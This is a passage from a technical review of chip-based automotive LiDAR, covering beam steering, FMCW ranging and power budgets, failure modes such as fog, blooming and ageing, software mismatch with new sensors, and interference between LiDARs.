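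Most of these chips steer the beam electronically only from side to side. To move it up and down, they change the laser's wavelength, which changes the angle at which the grating emits light. Wang and colleagues measured a shift of 0.138° per nanometre. Their laser's tuning range of just under 40 nanometres gave a vertical view of 5.2°. A 25° view would need about 180 nanometres of tuning.

The spacing rule also depends on the wavelength. The Danish array's spacing is half of 1,550 nanometres, and when the researchers tuned the laser down to 1,530 nanometres, a duplicate beam appeared with the main beam at 80°.

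Wang and colleagues put 20 W of laser light into their chip and got 1.5 W out in the main beams, which they call a record for continuous emission. The point where the optical fibres meet the chip reached 70 °C. *Integrated optical phased array* (2026), an overview of the field, predicts that practical large arrays will need amplifiers on the chip itself and new combinations of materials.

### Switching light between emitters

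In a focal plane array, a tree of optical switches sends light to one emitter at a time. A lens one focal length away turns the light into a beam, which points further to one side the further the emitter is from the centre.

A focal plane array is much easier to control than a phased array. It needs no phase calibration, and a switch tree with 16 outputs uses only four switches at a time. In a phased array, tiny manufacturing differences shift the phase of every emitter, and calibrating 128 channels can take around 100 hours, according to *Silicon Photonic Beam Steerer Based on Metalens Focal Plane Array* (Hsu, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026).

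However, the beam jumps from one fixed angle to the next, leaving blind spots in between. Hsu and colleagues filled the gaps by heating triangular areas of the chip, which bend the beam slightly, like a prism. With 15 channels, they could distinguish 45 directions across 62°, or one every 1.4°. At a distance of 250 m, that still leaves 6 m between directions. Without this technique, both kinds of array can distinguish only about as many directions as they have emitters. The device also took 10 to 20 microseconds to switch and lost about 98% of the light passing through it.

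The array that Rogers and colleagues built at the San Francisco company Pointcloud needs only 16 emitters. Each lights a patch of the scene, and a separate chip with 512 detector pixels measures the detail within the patches. The chip used just 4 mW of light and measured distances out to 75 m. But it read only eight pixels at a time and took 1.7 milliseconds for each group. It therefore produced about 4,700 points per second, roughly 1/2,500 of what a motorway sensor needs.

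Rogers and colleagues calculated that 1 W of light could extend the range to as much as 1 km or, with a better match between emitters and detectors, raise the rate to 5 million points per second at 75 m. These are alternative uses of the same watt, but a motorway sensor needs both range and speed.

### Measuring with a continuous beam

The Pointcloud array and the phased array built by Wang and colleagues both use FMCW ranging. FMCW uses a steady beam, which suits silicon chips better than intense pulses because such pulses cause losses in the chips' narrow light channels. FMCW also resists interference from sunlight and other LiDARs.

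The laser's frequency rises steadily for a few microseconds and then falls. Each rise or fall is called a chirp. The sensor keeps some of the outgoing light and mixes it with the returning light. By the time the light returns, the laser has moved to a different frequency, so the brightness of the mixed light rises and falls at a rate equal to the difference between the two frequencies. The further away the object is, the larger the difference.

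Movement also shifts the frequency of the echo, through the Doppler effect, and one chirp can't separate this shift from the effect of distance. Two chirps can. If μ is the rate at which the frequency changes, the differences during the rising and falling chirps are

f₁ = 2μr/c + 2v/λ

f₂ = 2μr/c − 2v/λ

where r is the distance and v is the speed at which the object is moving away. Adding and subtracting them gives

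r = c(f₁ + f₂) / 4μ

v = λ(f₁ − f₂) / 4

For example, suppose the frequency changes by 1 GHz in 10 microseconds and the sensor measures differences of 61.3 MHz and 138.7 MHz. Then the object is 150 m away and approaching at 30 m/s (108 km/h). A time-of-flight LiDAR would need at least two scans to estimate that speed.

The drawback is that two 10-microsecond chirps take 20 microseconds per point, so a sensor that measures 12 million points per second would need 240 beams at once.

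### The laser power for 250 metres

In *Coherent lidar for ride-hailing autonomous vehicles*, Piggott, Jiang and colleagues (2025) calculated how much light such a sensor would need. They work at Waymo, and Alexander Piggott previously helped build the Pointcloud chip. Their example sensor has a range of 250 m, a field of view of 120° by 25° and a resolution of 0.05°. It must have a 90% chance of detecting an object that reflects only 5% of the light, with no more than one false alarm per million distance bins. They say these requirements are typical of what carmakers ask for and what makers of time-of-flight LiDAR can already supply.

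An FMCW sensor collects light differently from a time-of-flight sensor. It can detect only light that matches the shape of its own beam, so a bigger lens does not simply gather more. The power it receives is

P(received) = λ²·η·R·P(sent) / (2πA)

where η is the share of light that survives the receiving optics, R is the object's reflectivity and A is the area of the beam where it hits the object. The team confirmed that the received power depends on the size of the spot, rather than directly on distance, in tests at 8 m and 15 m. The beam therefore has to stay narrow all the way out. In the example it starts 2 cm wide and spreads to a little over 3 cm at 250 m.

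About one photon in 41 billion then comes back. The rest of the calculation goes like this:

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Measurements per second | 12 million |
| Photons needed per chirp | 50 |
| Light energy sent per chirp | 0.26 microjoules |
| Light energy per measurement (two chirps) | 0.52 microjoules |
| Total laser power | 6.2 W |

Speckle raises the number of photons needed. It is a random pattern of bright and dark patches that laser light forms when it bounces off a rough surface, and sometimes the sensor sits in a dark patch. With a single measurement, the sensor in the example would need about 130 photons to detect the object 90% of the time. Combining four measurements with different speckle patterns reduces this to 50.

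The 6.2 W figure is for a system with perfect optics and a circulator, which separates outgoing from returning light but is too expensive for cars. Leaving out the circulator wastes half the light, and other losses raise the practical requirement to at least 10 to 20 W. A target with the usual 10% reflectivity would halve all these figures, but even 5 W is a lot for a photonic chip.

Lasers with a steady enough frequency are already on sale, but their light is hard to amplify cheaply. Fibre amplifiers can supply the power but cost too much for mass-market cars, while the best semiconductor amplifiers built into photonic chips produce about 100 mW per channel. A practical sensor therefore needs either 100 to 200 channels, all of which have to work, or a much stronger amplifier.

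Loss in the phased array itself further increases the power needed. At the efficiency of Wang and colleagues' chip, emitting 6.2 W would take about 83 W of input, before counting any loss on the way back. The chip's emitting area is only 8 mm by 5 mm, and a beam that starts narrower spreads more. By the Waymo team's formula, a beam that starts 1 cm wide would need 2.5 times the power of one that starts 2 cm wide.

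However, one reason to persist with solid-state steering is that a rotating sensor turns slightly while light travels to an object and back, so it ends up pointing at a different spot. At ten turns per second, the spot moves 2.6 cm on an object 250 m away, so it largely misses a beam about 3 cm wide. Piggott and colleagues conclude that spinning an FMCW LiDAR this fast is impractical much beyond 100 m. They prefer a beam that stays still for each measurement and then jumps, which is possible with electronic steering but not with a fast-moving mirror.

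### Spray and computing load

One beam often hits several things. It may clip the edge of a car and continue to the wall behind, or pass through leaves, rain or spray from a lorry's wheels. A driverless car's sensor has to detect the vehicle behind the spray, but an FMCW sensor using two chirps cannot match the echoes that come from the same object.

Suppose that, with the same chirps as before, a beam passes through spray 30 m away that is keeping pace with the car, then hits a vehicle 60 m away approaching at 10 m/s. The rising chirp gives frequency differences of 20 and 27.1 MHz, and the falling chirp gives 20 and 52.9 MHz. Pairing them correctly gives the true distances and speeds, but pairing them the other way gives one object at 35 m moving away at 2.7 m/s and another at 55 m approaching at 12.7 m/s. Both results are plausible, and the two chirps alone can't show which is correct.

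A third chirp with a different slope resolves almost all such cases. The sensor can also vary the phase of the light in a coded pattern. Piggott and colleagues think the problem can be solved, but the more complex methods need processing chips that companies cannot buy off the shelf.

Even the simple method requires a lot of computing. To find the frequency differences, the sensor runs a Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its component frequencies. In the Waymo example, each transform covers about 2,000 distance bins and takes about 110,000 operations. The sensor makes 12 million measurements per second, each with two chirps and four transforms per chirp. This requires 96 million transforms, or about 11 trillion operations, per second. That rate is comparable to what a high-end desktop graphics processor can do, so an affordable sensor would need a custom chip.

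### What was in production in late 2026

The solid-state LiDARs reaching customers in 2026 were used for less demanding tasks than looking ahead on a motorway. In July, Xiaomi presented the SkyNomad N90 Max, an SUV with a rear-facing solid-state LiDAR from RoboSense. Gasgoo's *SkyNomad N90 Max First to Feature RoboSense All-Solid-State LiDAR* (2026) describes the sensor as newly mass-produced. In September, RoboSense's E2, which uses the company's Peacock chip, went into its first mass-produced product, a robotic lawnmower, according to Gasgoo's *RoboSense's "Peacock" Begins Mass-Production Deployment* (2026).

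Phased arrays were further from the market. By 2023 Analog Photonics had delivered prototypes to automotive suppliers and expected to make large numbers of samples in 2025. Samples are for testing, so cars with the sensor would have come later even on that schedule.

Some companies were still developing long-range systems. In June 2026, the FMCW manufacturer Aeva agreed to develop a safety system for commercial vehicles with the supplier Bendix (*Bendix Selects Aeva to Develop Next-Generation Active Safety Production System*, AI Online, 2026). In August, Innoviz announced a project with a large carmaker to develop LiDAR-based perception for motorway driving (Leggett, *Innoviz to develop LiDAR-based perception stack for highway driving*, 2026). Both were development agreements, and a sensor that uses FMCW or has a long range can still have moving parts. Any new design also has to compete with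 mirror-steered sensors that cost about $150.

The distances in product brochures and research papers are hard to compare because the targets and tests differ so much:

| Sensor | Range | Target | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phased array (Wang and colleagues) | 10 m | Foam board | Measured indoors |
| Hesai FTX, solid-state | 30 m | Dark | Manufacturer's figure |
| Focal plane array (Rogers and colleagues) | 75 m | 30% reflectivity | Measured, 42% detected |
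| Hesai ATX, with a moving mirror | 230 m | 10% reflectivity | Manufacturer's figure |
| FMCW design study (Piggott and colleagues) | 250 m | 5% reflectivity | Calculated, 90% detected |

The 75 m result was for a target that reflects 30% of the light. With the Waymo team's detection formula and false-alarm limit, a target that reflects 10% would be detected only about one time in ten at that distance. The ATX's 230 m figure is for 10% reflectivity, and by Guo's fourth-root rule it would drop to about 190 m at 5%. That falls short of the Waymo example but is still far beyond anything the solid-state designs in the table have achieved in a test.

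Wang and colleagues calculate that an improved version of their phased array could reach 1.57 km, assuming four combined channels and much better cooling. They ran the ranging test with only 200 mW of light, so the existing chip can probably do better than 10 m. Their table lists 100 m as the range needed for autonomous driving, but a car travelling at 120 km/h on a wet road needs about 160 m to stop.

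## Which failures do chip-based sensors remove, keep and add?

A chip-based LiDAR has fewer parts that can wear out or work loose than a unit like Velodyne's HDL-64E. Fog, dirt and dark surfaces still shorten its range because they reduce the light that returns to the sensor. Chips have also made stray light a much worse problem. When thousands of detectors share a lens, light from a bright road sign can spread across many of them, hiding a person or creating an obstacle that isn't there.

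### Wear and vibration

*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) traces LiDAR hardware faults mainly to ageing components and mechanical wear. As a scanning mechanism wears, the sensor completes fewer scans per second, covers a narrower view and resolves less detail. This mainly affects rotating scanners, and to a lesser extent those with microscopic mirrors. *Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2026) adds that extreme cold can speed up the damage, because lubricants work less well and some materials turn brittle.

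Vibration can also knock lasers and detectors out of line. Li and Ibanez-Guzman call the rotating mechanism fragile under vibration, and in the HDL-64E each of the 64 glued pairs could shift separately. A chip-based unit has fewer joints that can move, but if the whole laser array shifts relative to the detector array, every channel goes out of line at once.

A chip-based sensor without moving parts would still tilt as much as a mechanical one when the car shakes. *An Automotive LiDAR Performance Test Method in Dynamic Driving Conditions* describes a test in which researchers followed another car along a country road in Nevada and tracked its centre in the point cloud. The measured height of the centre had a standard deviation of 0.24 m, which they warned could briefly make software lose the vehicle. If the other car was 30 m ahead, a sensor tilt of less than half a degree would explain that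 error.

Almost all the evidence on how long the sensors last comes from manufacturers. *Hesai Technology LiDAR Sensors*, an unofficial compilation of specifications, lists a design lifetime of more than 30,000 hours for Hesai's AT128, a semi-solid-state unit with a rotating mirror. That is over five times the 5,600 hours a private car might run, or about five years in a taxi that runs 16 hours a day.

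However, a design lifetime is only a target. Checking it would require the number of units that failed in service and the hours each had run, and no manufacturer appears to publish these figures. Velodyne gave no working life for the HDL-64E, so there is no baseline for calculating how much longer the newer sensors last. The level-crossing survey describes long-term data on solid-state units as limited.

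Hesai's *AT128 Empowers HiPhi Z to Provide a Futuristic Travel Experience* also argues that the AT128's 128 lasers make it safer, because a LiDAR with only one or a few lasers loses much of its view when one fails. Hesai's *AT128* gives a vertical resolution of 0.2°, so losing one laser would widen one gap between lines from 35 cm to 70 cm at 100 m. The car would lose some detail but still detect most obstacles. This protection is not new, since the HDL-64E could also survive the loss of one of its 64 lasers.

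Chips increase the risk of a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables several supposedly independent parts. If all the channels depend on one processor or power supply, its failure stops them all. A software fault can also affect many vehicles at once. According to an AI-generated summary in OECD's *Hesai Lidar Malfunction Disrupts US Autonomous Fleets Amid National Security Concerns* (2026), an error in Hesai's firmware, the software built into its sensors, disrupted several US fleets for more than 24 hours.

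### Fog

Fog weakens the laser light twice, on the way out and on the way back. *FogDrive* (2026), which presents a simulated driving dataset, models the loss as

P(received) ∝ P(sent) · exp(−2αR)

where R is the distance to the object and α depends on how thick the fog is. The dataset defines visibility, V, as the distance at which an object's contrast drops to 5% of its clear-air value, which makes α about 3/V.

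The table shows how far a LiDAR that reaches 250 m in clear air would reach at the dataset's three fog densities. The calculation combines this formula with the usual weakening of the echo with the square of the distance, assuming that the sensor needs as strong an echo as in clear air. The last column gives the highest speed from which a car could stop within that range on wet asphalt, assuming a friction coefficient of 0.4 and a half-second reaction time.

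| Visibility | Light that survives 50 m out and back | Range | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air | Nearly 100% | 250 m | 152 km/h |
| 165 m | 16% | 70 m | 78 km/h |
| 100 m | 5% | 52 m | 66 km/h |
| 50 m | 0.25% | 34 m | 52 km/h |

In all three fogs, the LiDAR's range is shorter than the visibility. The real range would be shorter still, because the calculation leaves out the light the fog reflects. In the FogDrive model, the sensor reports a point in the fog whenever the fog's echo is stronger than the object's.

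In *Fog-FWL*, Ikeda, Oishi and colleagues (2026) measured this effect with a SPAD LiDAR in an outdoor car park. They placed one to three vehicles 10 to 20 m from the sensor, used a machine to blow fog in front of the vehicles, and recorded 7,527 complete scans. The sensor kept the full histogram of detections in each direction. They checked whether the object's echo was among the three strongest peaks, because typical LiDARs report only the strongest two or three.

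When at least 70% of the clear-air echo remained in fog, one of the three strongest peaks came from the vehicle for 87.1% of the beams aimed at it. The figure fell to 65.8% when between 40% and 70% of the echo remained, and to 34.9% when less than 40% did. In that thickest fog, a sensor that reported only the strongest peak would have detected the vehicle with 11.6% of the beams. These vehicles were at most 20 m away. The researchers did not measure visibility in metres, so it is hard to say how common such fog is on real roads.

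Software can often recognise a car from a fraction of its usual points. *Effect of Fog Particle Size Distribution on 3D Object Detection* (2024) simulated strong fog and found that the accuracy of car detection fell by only about 10%. But a tyre that returns only three points in clear air is likely to be missed if fog removes any of them.

More channels probably won't help much in fog. *Hybrid Human-Machine Perception via Adaptive LiDAR for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* simulated sensors with either extra range or extra resolution in the area outside the driver's view. In the denser fog, the sensors with extra range detected an approaching vehicle about one second earlier than a standard LiDAR. Extra resolution did not change the detection time.

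Better processing on SPAD chips might also recover an object's echo when it is in the histogram but too weak to rank among the top three peaks. Ikeda and colleagues built their dataset to test this idea but have not yet reported results for any recovery method.

### Rain, spray and dirt

Raindrops and snowflakes also scatter the beam and return false echoes. Waymo says it redesigned its sixth-generation LiDAR to work better in bad weather and through heavy road spray on motorways. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* adds that heating elements and an automatic cleaning system keep the sensors clear. Neither announcement gives the LiDAR's range in a given amount of rain, so outsiders cannot judge how much it has improved.

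Dirt on a LiDAR sensor's window can reduce valid readings more than particles in the air do. *AVD* (2026), which describes a remotely driven wheelchair, compared readings in clear conditions, in mist, in dust, and with a thin film over the window. The sensor kept 95.9% of its valid readings in mist and 92.6% in dust, but only 76.6% with the film.

The nearby surfaces were only about 0.1 to 1 m away, so the light passed through very little mist or dust. A car's LiDAR would have to measure through a hundred times as much. The test also counted valid readings without checking whether they came from the intended target, and the mix of targets and distances differed between conditions.

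A film on the sensor's window weakens echoes by the same factor at every distance. If the film lets through half the light in each direction, it cuts the echo to a quarter of its strength and stray sunlight to half. In bright sunlight, a range of 250 m would then fall to about 150 m, which is less than a car needs to stop from 120 km/h on wet asphalt.

### Dark and thin objects

Dark objects remain difficult to detect because they return little light. A flash LiDAR has to collect echoes from them for longer, and Liu and colleagues explain that designers usually set the number of pulses for the worst case, a target with 10% reflectivity at maximum range. If the car is travelling at 50 km/h, it moves 1.4 m in a tenth of a second while the sensor collects echoes, so the echo from a stationary wall would spread across nine 15 cm bins instead of one or two. A mirror-steered unit mostly avoids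 this blur because it measures each direction in a fraction of a millisecond.

Liu and colleagues tested a partial remedy in which each pixel reports a distance as soon as its echo is clear enough. Pixels aimed at bright objects can report before the others, but those aimed at dark objects still need the long exposure.

Chips can make lidar less likely to miss thin objects. The AT128's scan lines are 7 cm apart at 20 m, so a level chain 3 cm thick can hang between two of them and be missed. At 10 m the gap is 3.5 cm and a line will probably hit the chain, but a car travelling at 30 km/h needs about 9 m of that to stop on a dry road. At 0.0125°, the finest vertical resolution in Hesai's current AT series, four or five lines would hit the same chain at 30 m. Part of each beam's light may still pass the chain or go through its links, which weakens the echo.

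### Waymo's collisions with chains and gates

Even if a LiDAR returns points from a chain, the software may not treat them as an obstacle. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers 1,212 self-driving vehicles that ran software from before 7 November 2024. In May 2024 the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, asked Waymo about seven collisions with chains or gates, the earliest from December 2022. Waymo later reported nine more, and none of the sixteen caused an injury.

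According to the report, the fault lay in either "the manner in which the object was detected" or the system's response to the detection. The field for the cause is blank, and nothing in the report shows whether the LiDAR returned any points from the chains. The sensor may have missed some of them. Or it may have returned a thin row of points, and the software either discarded them as noise or registered an obstacle but misjudged whether the car could pass.

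Waymo's remedy was a software update, which reached every vehicle by 26 December 2024 and left the sensors unchanged. Waymo says the update significantly reduced the likelihood of such collisions, and NHTSA (2025) also filed the defect under self-driving software. The sensors must therefore have collected enough information to prevent at least some of the crashes, as Uber's sensors had in Tempe. But Waymo gives no collision rates from before and after the update, and the latest of the sixteen collisions happened on 11 December 2024, after the rollout had begun. The report does not specify which software version that car was running.

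### Light that spreads across the chip

Road signs, number plates and safety vests contain retroreflectors, materials that send light straight back to its source. Blooming occurs when the echo is so strong that some of its light bounces between the lens and the detector chip and lands on the wrong pixels.

Even a tiny leak of light between pixels can create a false object. A reflective sign can be about 10,000 times as bright as clothing that reflects 10% of the light, so if one part in 10,000 of the sign's light reaches a neighbouring pixel, it produces as strong an echo there as a person in dark clothes at the same distance. The false echo arrives at the same time as the sign's, so the sensor reports an object beside the sign at the same distance. Gump, Henley and colleagues (2026) warn in *Ghosts in the Point Clouds* that an overhead sign could produce a phantom wall across a motorway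 and make a car brake, and that the sensor could miss a real child under a stop sign.

The HDL-64E largely avoided blooming by using no more than two detectors at a time. The best-known driving datasets come from sensors like it, so researchers have given blooming little attention.

Gump and colleagues tested a remedy on a commercial SPAD LiDAR with 192 by 256 pixels, which activates six rows at a time. It works in four steps:

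1. Shine an infrared torch at the sensor from 49 positions and record how light meant for one pixel spreads to the others.
2. Correct the strength and timing of the brightest echoes, which the detectors misreport.
3. Use the recorded pattern to predict how much stray light each echo could contain.
4. For each pixel, keep the echo that stray light is least likely to explain.

Suppose the sensor fires 1,000 pulses and stray light is predicted to cause 20 detections. An echo with 22 detections is probably blooming, but 60 would be far too many for stray light alone, so a real object is probably there.

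The method removed much of the blooming in scenes with a stop sign, traffic cones and a safety vest. It also recovered a black mannequin, standing in for a child, at the same distance as a stop sign. However, the team has not tested it in outdoor traffic, where sunlight is stronger. Each sensor needs its own calibration, and dust, condensation or scratches on the optics could make that calibration less accurate.

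Waymo says its latest LiDAR avoids distortion near highly reflective signs, but does not publish test results.

Light can also leak between pixels within the chip. When a SPAD fires, it emits a few photons, which can trigger a neighbouring pixel. Gump and colleagues consider this a smaller problem because it affects only nearby pixels and manufacturers can largely prevent it by etching deep trenches between them.

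### Saturated detectors

A retroreflector also overwhelms the pixels that should receive its light. *VisionSIM* (2026) used the same model of sensor to record a reflective stop sign in a laboratory. After light from the sign triggers the sensor's SPADs, they can't detect more light for about 11 nanoseconds (their dead time), so they miss anything in the same beam up to 1.65 m behind the sign. The sign also appears dimmer and, like other bright objects, slightly closer than it is.

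This error makes blooming harder to correct. The sign's echo shifts to an earlier time, but the much weaker stray light in other pixels does not. Gump and colleagues tried a correction method from photography that treats each moment in the recording as a separate picture. It worked when a filter over the laser cut its light by a factor of 10,000, but failed at normal power because the sign and its stray light appeared in different pictures.

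The counters on the chip can fill up too. The sensor in these tests can store at most 4,096 detections per time bin in each exposure, so the researchers used very short exposures to stay below the limit.

### Heat and ageing

In both old and new designs, lasers lose power and detectors lose sensitivity with age. By Guo's square-root rule, a LiDAR with a range of 250 m could lose about 40% of its laser power before its range dropped to 192 m, the stopping distance on wet asphalt with a slower reaction. A fading laser can be hard to notice in everyday use because dark, distant objects disappear first, while nearby objects still return plenty of points.

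Smaller sensors also have less room to shed heat. The AT128 uses 13.5 watts in about 0.76 litres, while the older HDL-64E used nearly 50 watts in about 7.9 litres, so the newer unit produces almost three times as much heat per litre. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* lists poor heat management as a threat to radar performance and reliability, and tightly packed laser chips probably face a similar risk.

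### Narrow views and invented points

Each AT128 has a 120° field of view, so three could just cover the full circle around a car, with no overlap. According to the unofficial compilation of Hesai specifications, the Chinese driverless-taxi company Pony.ai uses four on each of its seventh-generation taxis.

Using four chip-based lidar units instead of one spinning unit creates more chances for a unit to fail. If each had an independent 1% chance of failing in a given year, the chance of at least one of the four failing would be 3.9%. But a car that loses one of the four keeps most of its lidar view, whereas a car that loses its only spinning unit has no lidar view left. The car's other sensors and backups determine what it can safely do next.

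Several units also need to be carefully aligned with one another. If the alignment between two neighbouring sensors is off by 0.2°, an object 100 m away on the boundary between them will appear in two places 35 cm apart.

Manufacturers can also use software to add points between those the sensor measured. Yang Xinlin, an industry insider interviewed by 雷峰网, warns that such software can hallucinate and cause fatal accidents. Yang was arguing for sensors with more real channels and gives no example, but one possible case is a tyre lying on the road between two measured lines. The simplest way to fill the gap is to draw flat road, which makes the point cloud look more complete but hides from the car's software that nothing was measured there. Buyers therefore have reason to ask how many of a sensor's advertised lines it actually measures.

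### When new sensors meet old software

Changing the LiDAR can make the driving software less accurate even if the new sensor is better. Sensors differ in their scan pattern, which *Velocity Estimation from LiDAR Sensors Motion Distortion Effect* defines as the directions in which a sensor sends its pulses and the order of those pulses. A spinning unit traces neat rings on the road. A semi-solid-state unit may trace curves that bunch together or cross, and it concentrates its points in front of the car.

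Software can come to depend on these patterns. Junior, Stanford's 2007 car, detected kerbs by looking for rings that were too close together, a test that only works if the sensor produces rings. Neural networks learn to rely on similar patterns in their training data, such as how many points a car usually returns and how they are arranged. Timing also matters. A LiDAR that spins ten times a second sweeps across a car that spans 10° of its view in about 3 milliseconds. A sensor that crosses the same car several times during a tenth of a second would record it at positions up to 3 m apart if it were approaching at 30 m/s.

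Palos and García (2026), in *GHySSeg*, tested software designed for spinning LiDARs on a Seyond Falcon, a semi-solid-state unit, mounted at the top of the windscreen of two cars in Spain. They labelled 100 frames by hand and used each program to mark the road. The score, intersection over union (IoU), is the number of points correctly marked as road divided by the number that belong to the road, were marked as road, or both.

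| Program | Designed for or trained on | Road IoU |
|---|---|---|
| GHySSeg | Semi-solid-state LiDAR | 0.907 |
| WaffleIron (neural network) | Spinning LiDAR | 0.785 |
| Patchwork++ (geometric rules) | Spinning LiDAR | 0.727 |
| PTv3 (neural network) | Spinning LiDAR | 0.283 |

PTv3 found only about a third of the road points. A separate ground-detection test used another neural network, GndNet. About a quarter of the points it labelled as ground belonged to something else, which could make a car treat an obstacle as a surface it can drive on.

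Factors other than the scan pattern also contributed to the differences. The neural networks were trained on data from other places and mounting positions, and Palos and García did not retrain them because no large enough labelled dataset existed. They designed GHySSeg, however, for this kind of sensor. Still, WaffleIron and PTv3 were tested on the same frames, and the gap between them suggests that some networks handle a new sensor much better than others.

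In *Domain Adaptation for Different Sensor Configurations in 3D Object Detection*, Tanaka, Tan and Yamashita (2025) ruled out some of the other explanations by collecting data from a self-driving taxi and a self-driving bus in the same region of Japan and labelling both sets by the same rules. The taxi had a 128-channel LiDAR on the roof and several 16-channel units around it. The bus had 40-channel and 64-channel units, including some at its front corners. All the main sensors were mechanical, so the experiment tested a change in the number, type and position of the LiDARs, not a move to chip-based sensors.

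The researchers trained the same detector in several ways and tested each version on the bus's data. The scores are mean average precision (mAP) on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Training | Overall mAP | Buses | Pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi data only | 53.1 | 36.4 | 65.0 |
| Taxi data, then 10% of the bus data | 61.8 | 70.9 | 64.5 |
| Taxi data, then all the bus data | 64.6 | 82.1 | 64.6 |
| Both together, then part of the network retrained on bus data | 65.6 | 89.5 | 62.6 |

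A detector trained only on the bus's data scored 62.0, about 9 points higher than the taxi's detector used unchanged. Training the taxi's detector further on a tenth of the bus's data, at most about 1,300 labelled frames, closed nearly all of that gap. The change of sensors hardly affected the detection of pedestrians but made the detection of buses much worse.

When Tanaka and colleagues used a larger detector to label the bus's data automatically, further training on those labels lowered the overall score to 52.0 and the pedestrian score to 58.6. A company that changes its LiDAR can therefore recover most of the lost accuracy, but it probably needs people to label some new data first.

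Developers can also prepare their software before they know which sensor they will use next. In *Robust LIDAR Sensor-to-Sensor Domain Generalization via Accumulated-Point Scene Completion*, Rist, Triess and colleagues (2026) trained networks to label every point in a scan, then tested them on datasets from other LiDARs. A network trained on Waymo's data had an average IoU of 74.7% on that dataset but 43.4% on nuScenes, which uses a 32-channel sensor.

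The remedy combined many successive scans into a denser model of the scene and trained the network to predict that model as well as the labels. This encouraged the network to learn the shapes of surfaces instead of the pattern of points on them. The score on nuScenes rose to 50.2%, still far below the 69.7% of a network trained on nuScenes itself, while the score on KITTI, the early German dataset, fell slightly from 49.2% to 47.5%. The datasets also differ in their roads and traffic, so the sensor explains only part of the original drop.

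### How the three designs compare

Gasgoo's *Hesai Technology launches OT128 360° LiDAR* reports that the spinning OT128 shares over 95% of its core components with the AT128, so it probably has some of the AT128's weaknesses. The "spinning" column below describes the older HDL-64E.

| Failure | Spinning | Semi-solid-state | Solid-state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical wear | Affects the bearing, motor and rotary coupling | Affects the moving mirror | None |
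| Lasers and detectors out of line | Can affect each pair separately | Can affect a whole array at once | Can affect a whole array at once |
| Fog, spray and dirt | Shorten the range | Shorten the range | Shorten a range that is already small |
| Thin objects | Can fall into wide gaps between lines | Easier to detect with many channels | Depends on the number of pixels |
| Blooming | Rare, because few detectors work at once | Possible among detectors that work together | Most widespread if all pixels work at once |
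| Movement of the car | Distorts the point cloud | Distorts the point cloud | Can blur distances in flash units |
| Limited view | Covers 360° but not the ground close by | Covers about 120° | Covers up to 180° in Hesai's short-range FTX |
| Mismatch with existing software | Small, because most training data match | Often needs new labelled data | Often needs new labelled data |
| Evidence on lifetime | Velodyne gave no working life | Manufacturers' design targets | Very little long-term data |

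## Can other light sources jam or deceive a LiDAR?

A LiDAR detector responds to any light of the right wavelength, so it can register a pulse from another car's LiDAR as an echo of its own. In tests, accidental interference has mostly caused minor errors. Deliberate interference has caused far more serious ones. Researchers have used it to make cars and pedestrians disappear from the point cloud, even with newer chip-based sensors.

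### When many LiDARs share a road

*Recognition and Suppression of Interference Between SPAD-Based Direct Time-of-Flight Systems* (Grollius, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of accidental interference. Interference is direct when one LiDAR shines straight into another, and indirect when both light the same object and one picks up the other's reflection. Either way, the measured distance is wrong because the two sensors fire at different moments. A pulse from the other LiDAR that arrives 200 nanoseconds after the sensor fires registers as an object 30 m away, regardless of what is actually there.

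When Grollius placed two SPAD LiDARs face to face, the light from one fell almost entirely on a single pixel of the other. Software could detect such an error by comparing that pixel with its neighbours. When both sensors pointed at the same flat target, light from the other sensor covered a large part of the detector, so comparing neighbouring pixels would not help.

Indirect interference, which comes from scattered light, causes larger errors than direct interference. Popko, Gaylord and Valenta (2020), in *Interference measurements between single-beam, mechanical scanning, time-of-flight lidars*, found that direct interference was 10 to 100 times as common but shifted distances by less than 1 m on average. The average error from indirect interference was 100 to 10,000 times larger. SPIE's *Lidar Drives Toward the Future* concludes that scattered light could be the greater risk for self-driving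 cars.

Grollius also calculated how often one LiDAR would be measuring while at least one other was doing the same. If each sensor measures for a share m of the time and there are n others nearby, the chance of an overlap is

1 − (1 − m)ⁿ

The sensors in the example fire 1,000 pulses per scan and, after each pulse, wait long enough for an echo to return from their maximum range. The pulse rates for the two road scenarios appear to be swapped in the published results, so the last column gives values recalculated from the listed settings.

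| Scenario | Range | Scans per second | Other LiDARs | Chance of overlap, published | Chance of overlap, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 250 m | 10 | 3 | 42.2% | 4.9% |
| Junction | 50 m | 100 | 5 | 1.7% | 15.6% |

Even the lower figures are too high to ignore, but an overlap in time is not enough to cause an error. The sensors must also point the right way, and the foreign pulses must repeatedly arrive after the same delay to build up a peak in the histogram. Suppose two units of the same model fire 10,000 times a second, but their clocks differ by six parts per million. Each foreign pulse then arrives 0.6 nanoseconds later than the last. Over 1,000 pulses, the foreign light spreads across 90 m of apparent distance and looks much like daylight.

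If the two rates match more closely, the foreign pulses do form a peak. Grollius's sensor records only the first photon after each pulse, so a strong foreign pulse can also stop it from recording a real echo that arrives later. The sensor then reports the wrong distance, and the histogram shows no sign of the error.

*ShanghaiTech Mapping Robot is All You Need* (2024) reports a test in which a robot's LiDARs and depth cameras faced a white wall and ran first separately, then together. When they ran together, two LiDAR models, the RoboSense Bpearl and the Livox Avia, produced stray points behind the wall or below the floor, but they still detected every real object. The other LiDARs were unaffected.

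Stray points matter more when software has to detect small objects. *SSCATeR* (2025) tested two neural networks that detect drones. It attributed 20 of one network's 106 false detections, and 33 of the other's 332, to light from a second LiDAR. The indirect light was about as bright as a drone's echo, which made the two easy to confuse.

None of these tests reproduced a busy motorway where most cars carry a LiDAR. ISO's draft international standard *Road vehicles — Test method for automotive lidar* includes resistance to interference and "ghost points" among the characteristics to test.

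### Random timing and pulse signatures

Manufacturers have two main defences, random pulse timing and pulse signatures. Yoshida, Sato and colleagues (2026) point out in *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* that manufacturers introduced both to deal with interference from other LiDARs, not attackers.

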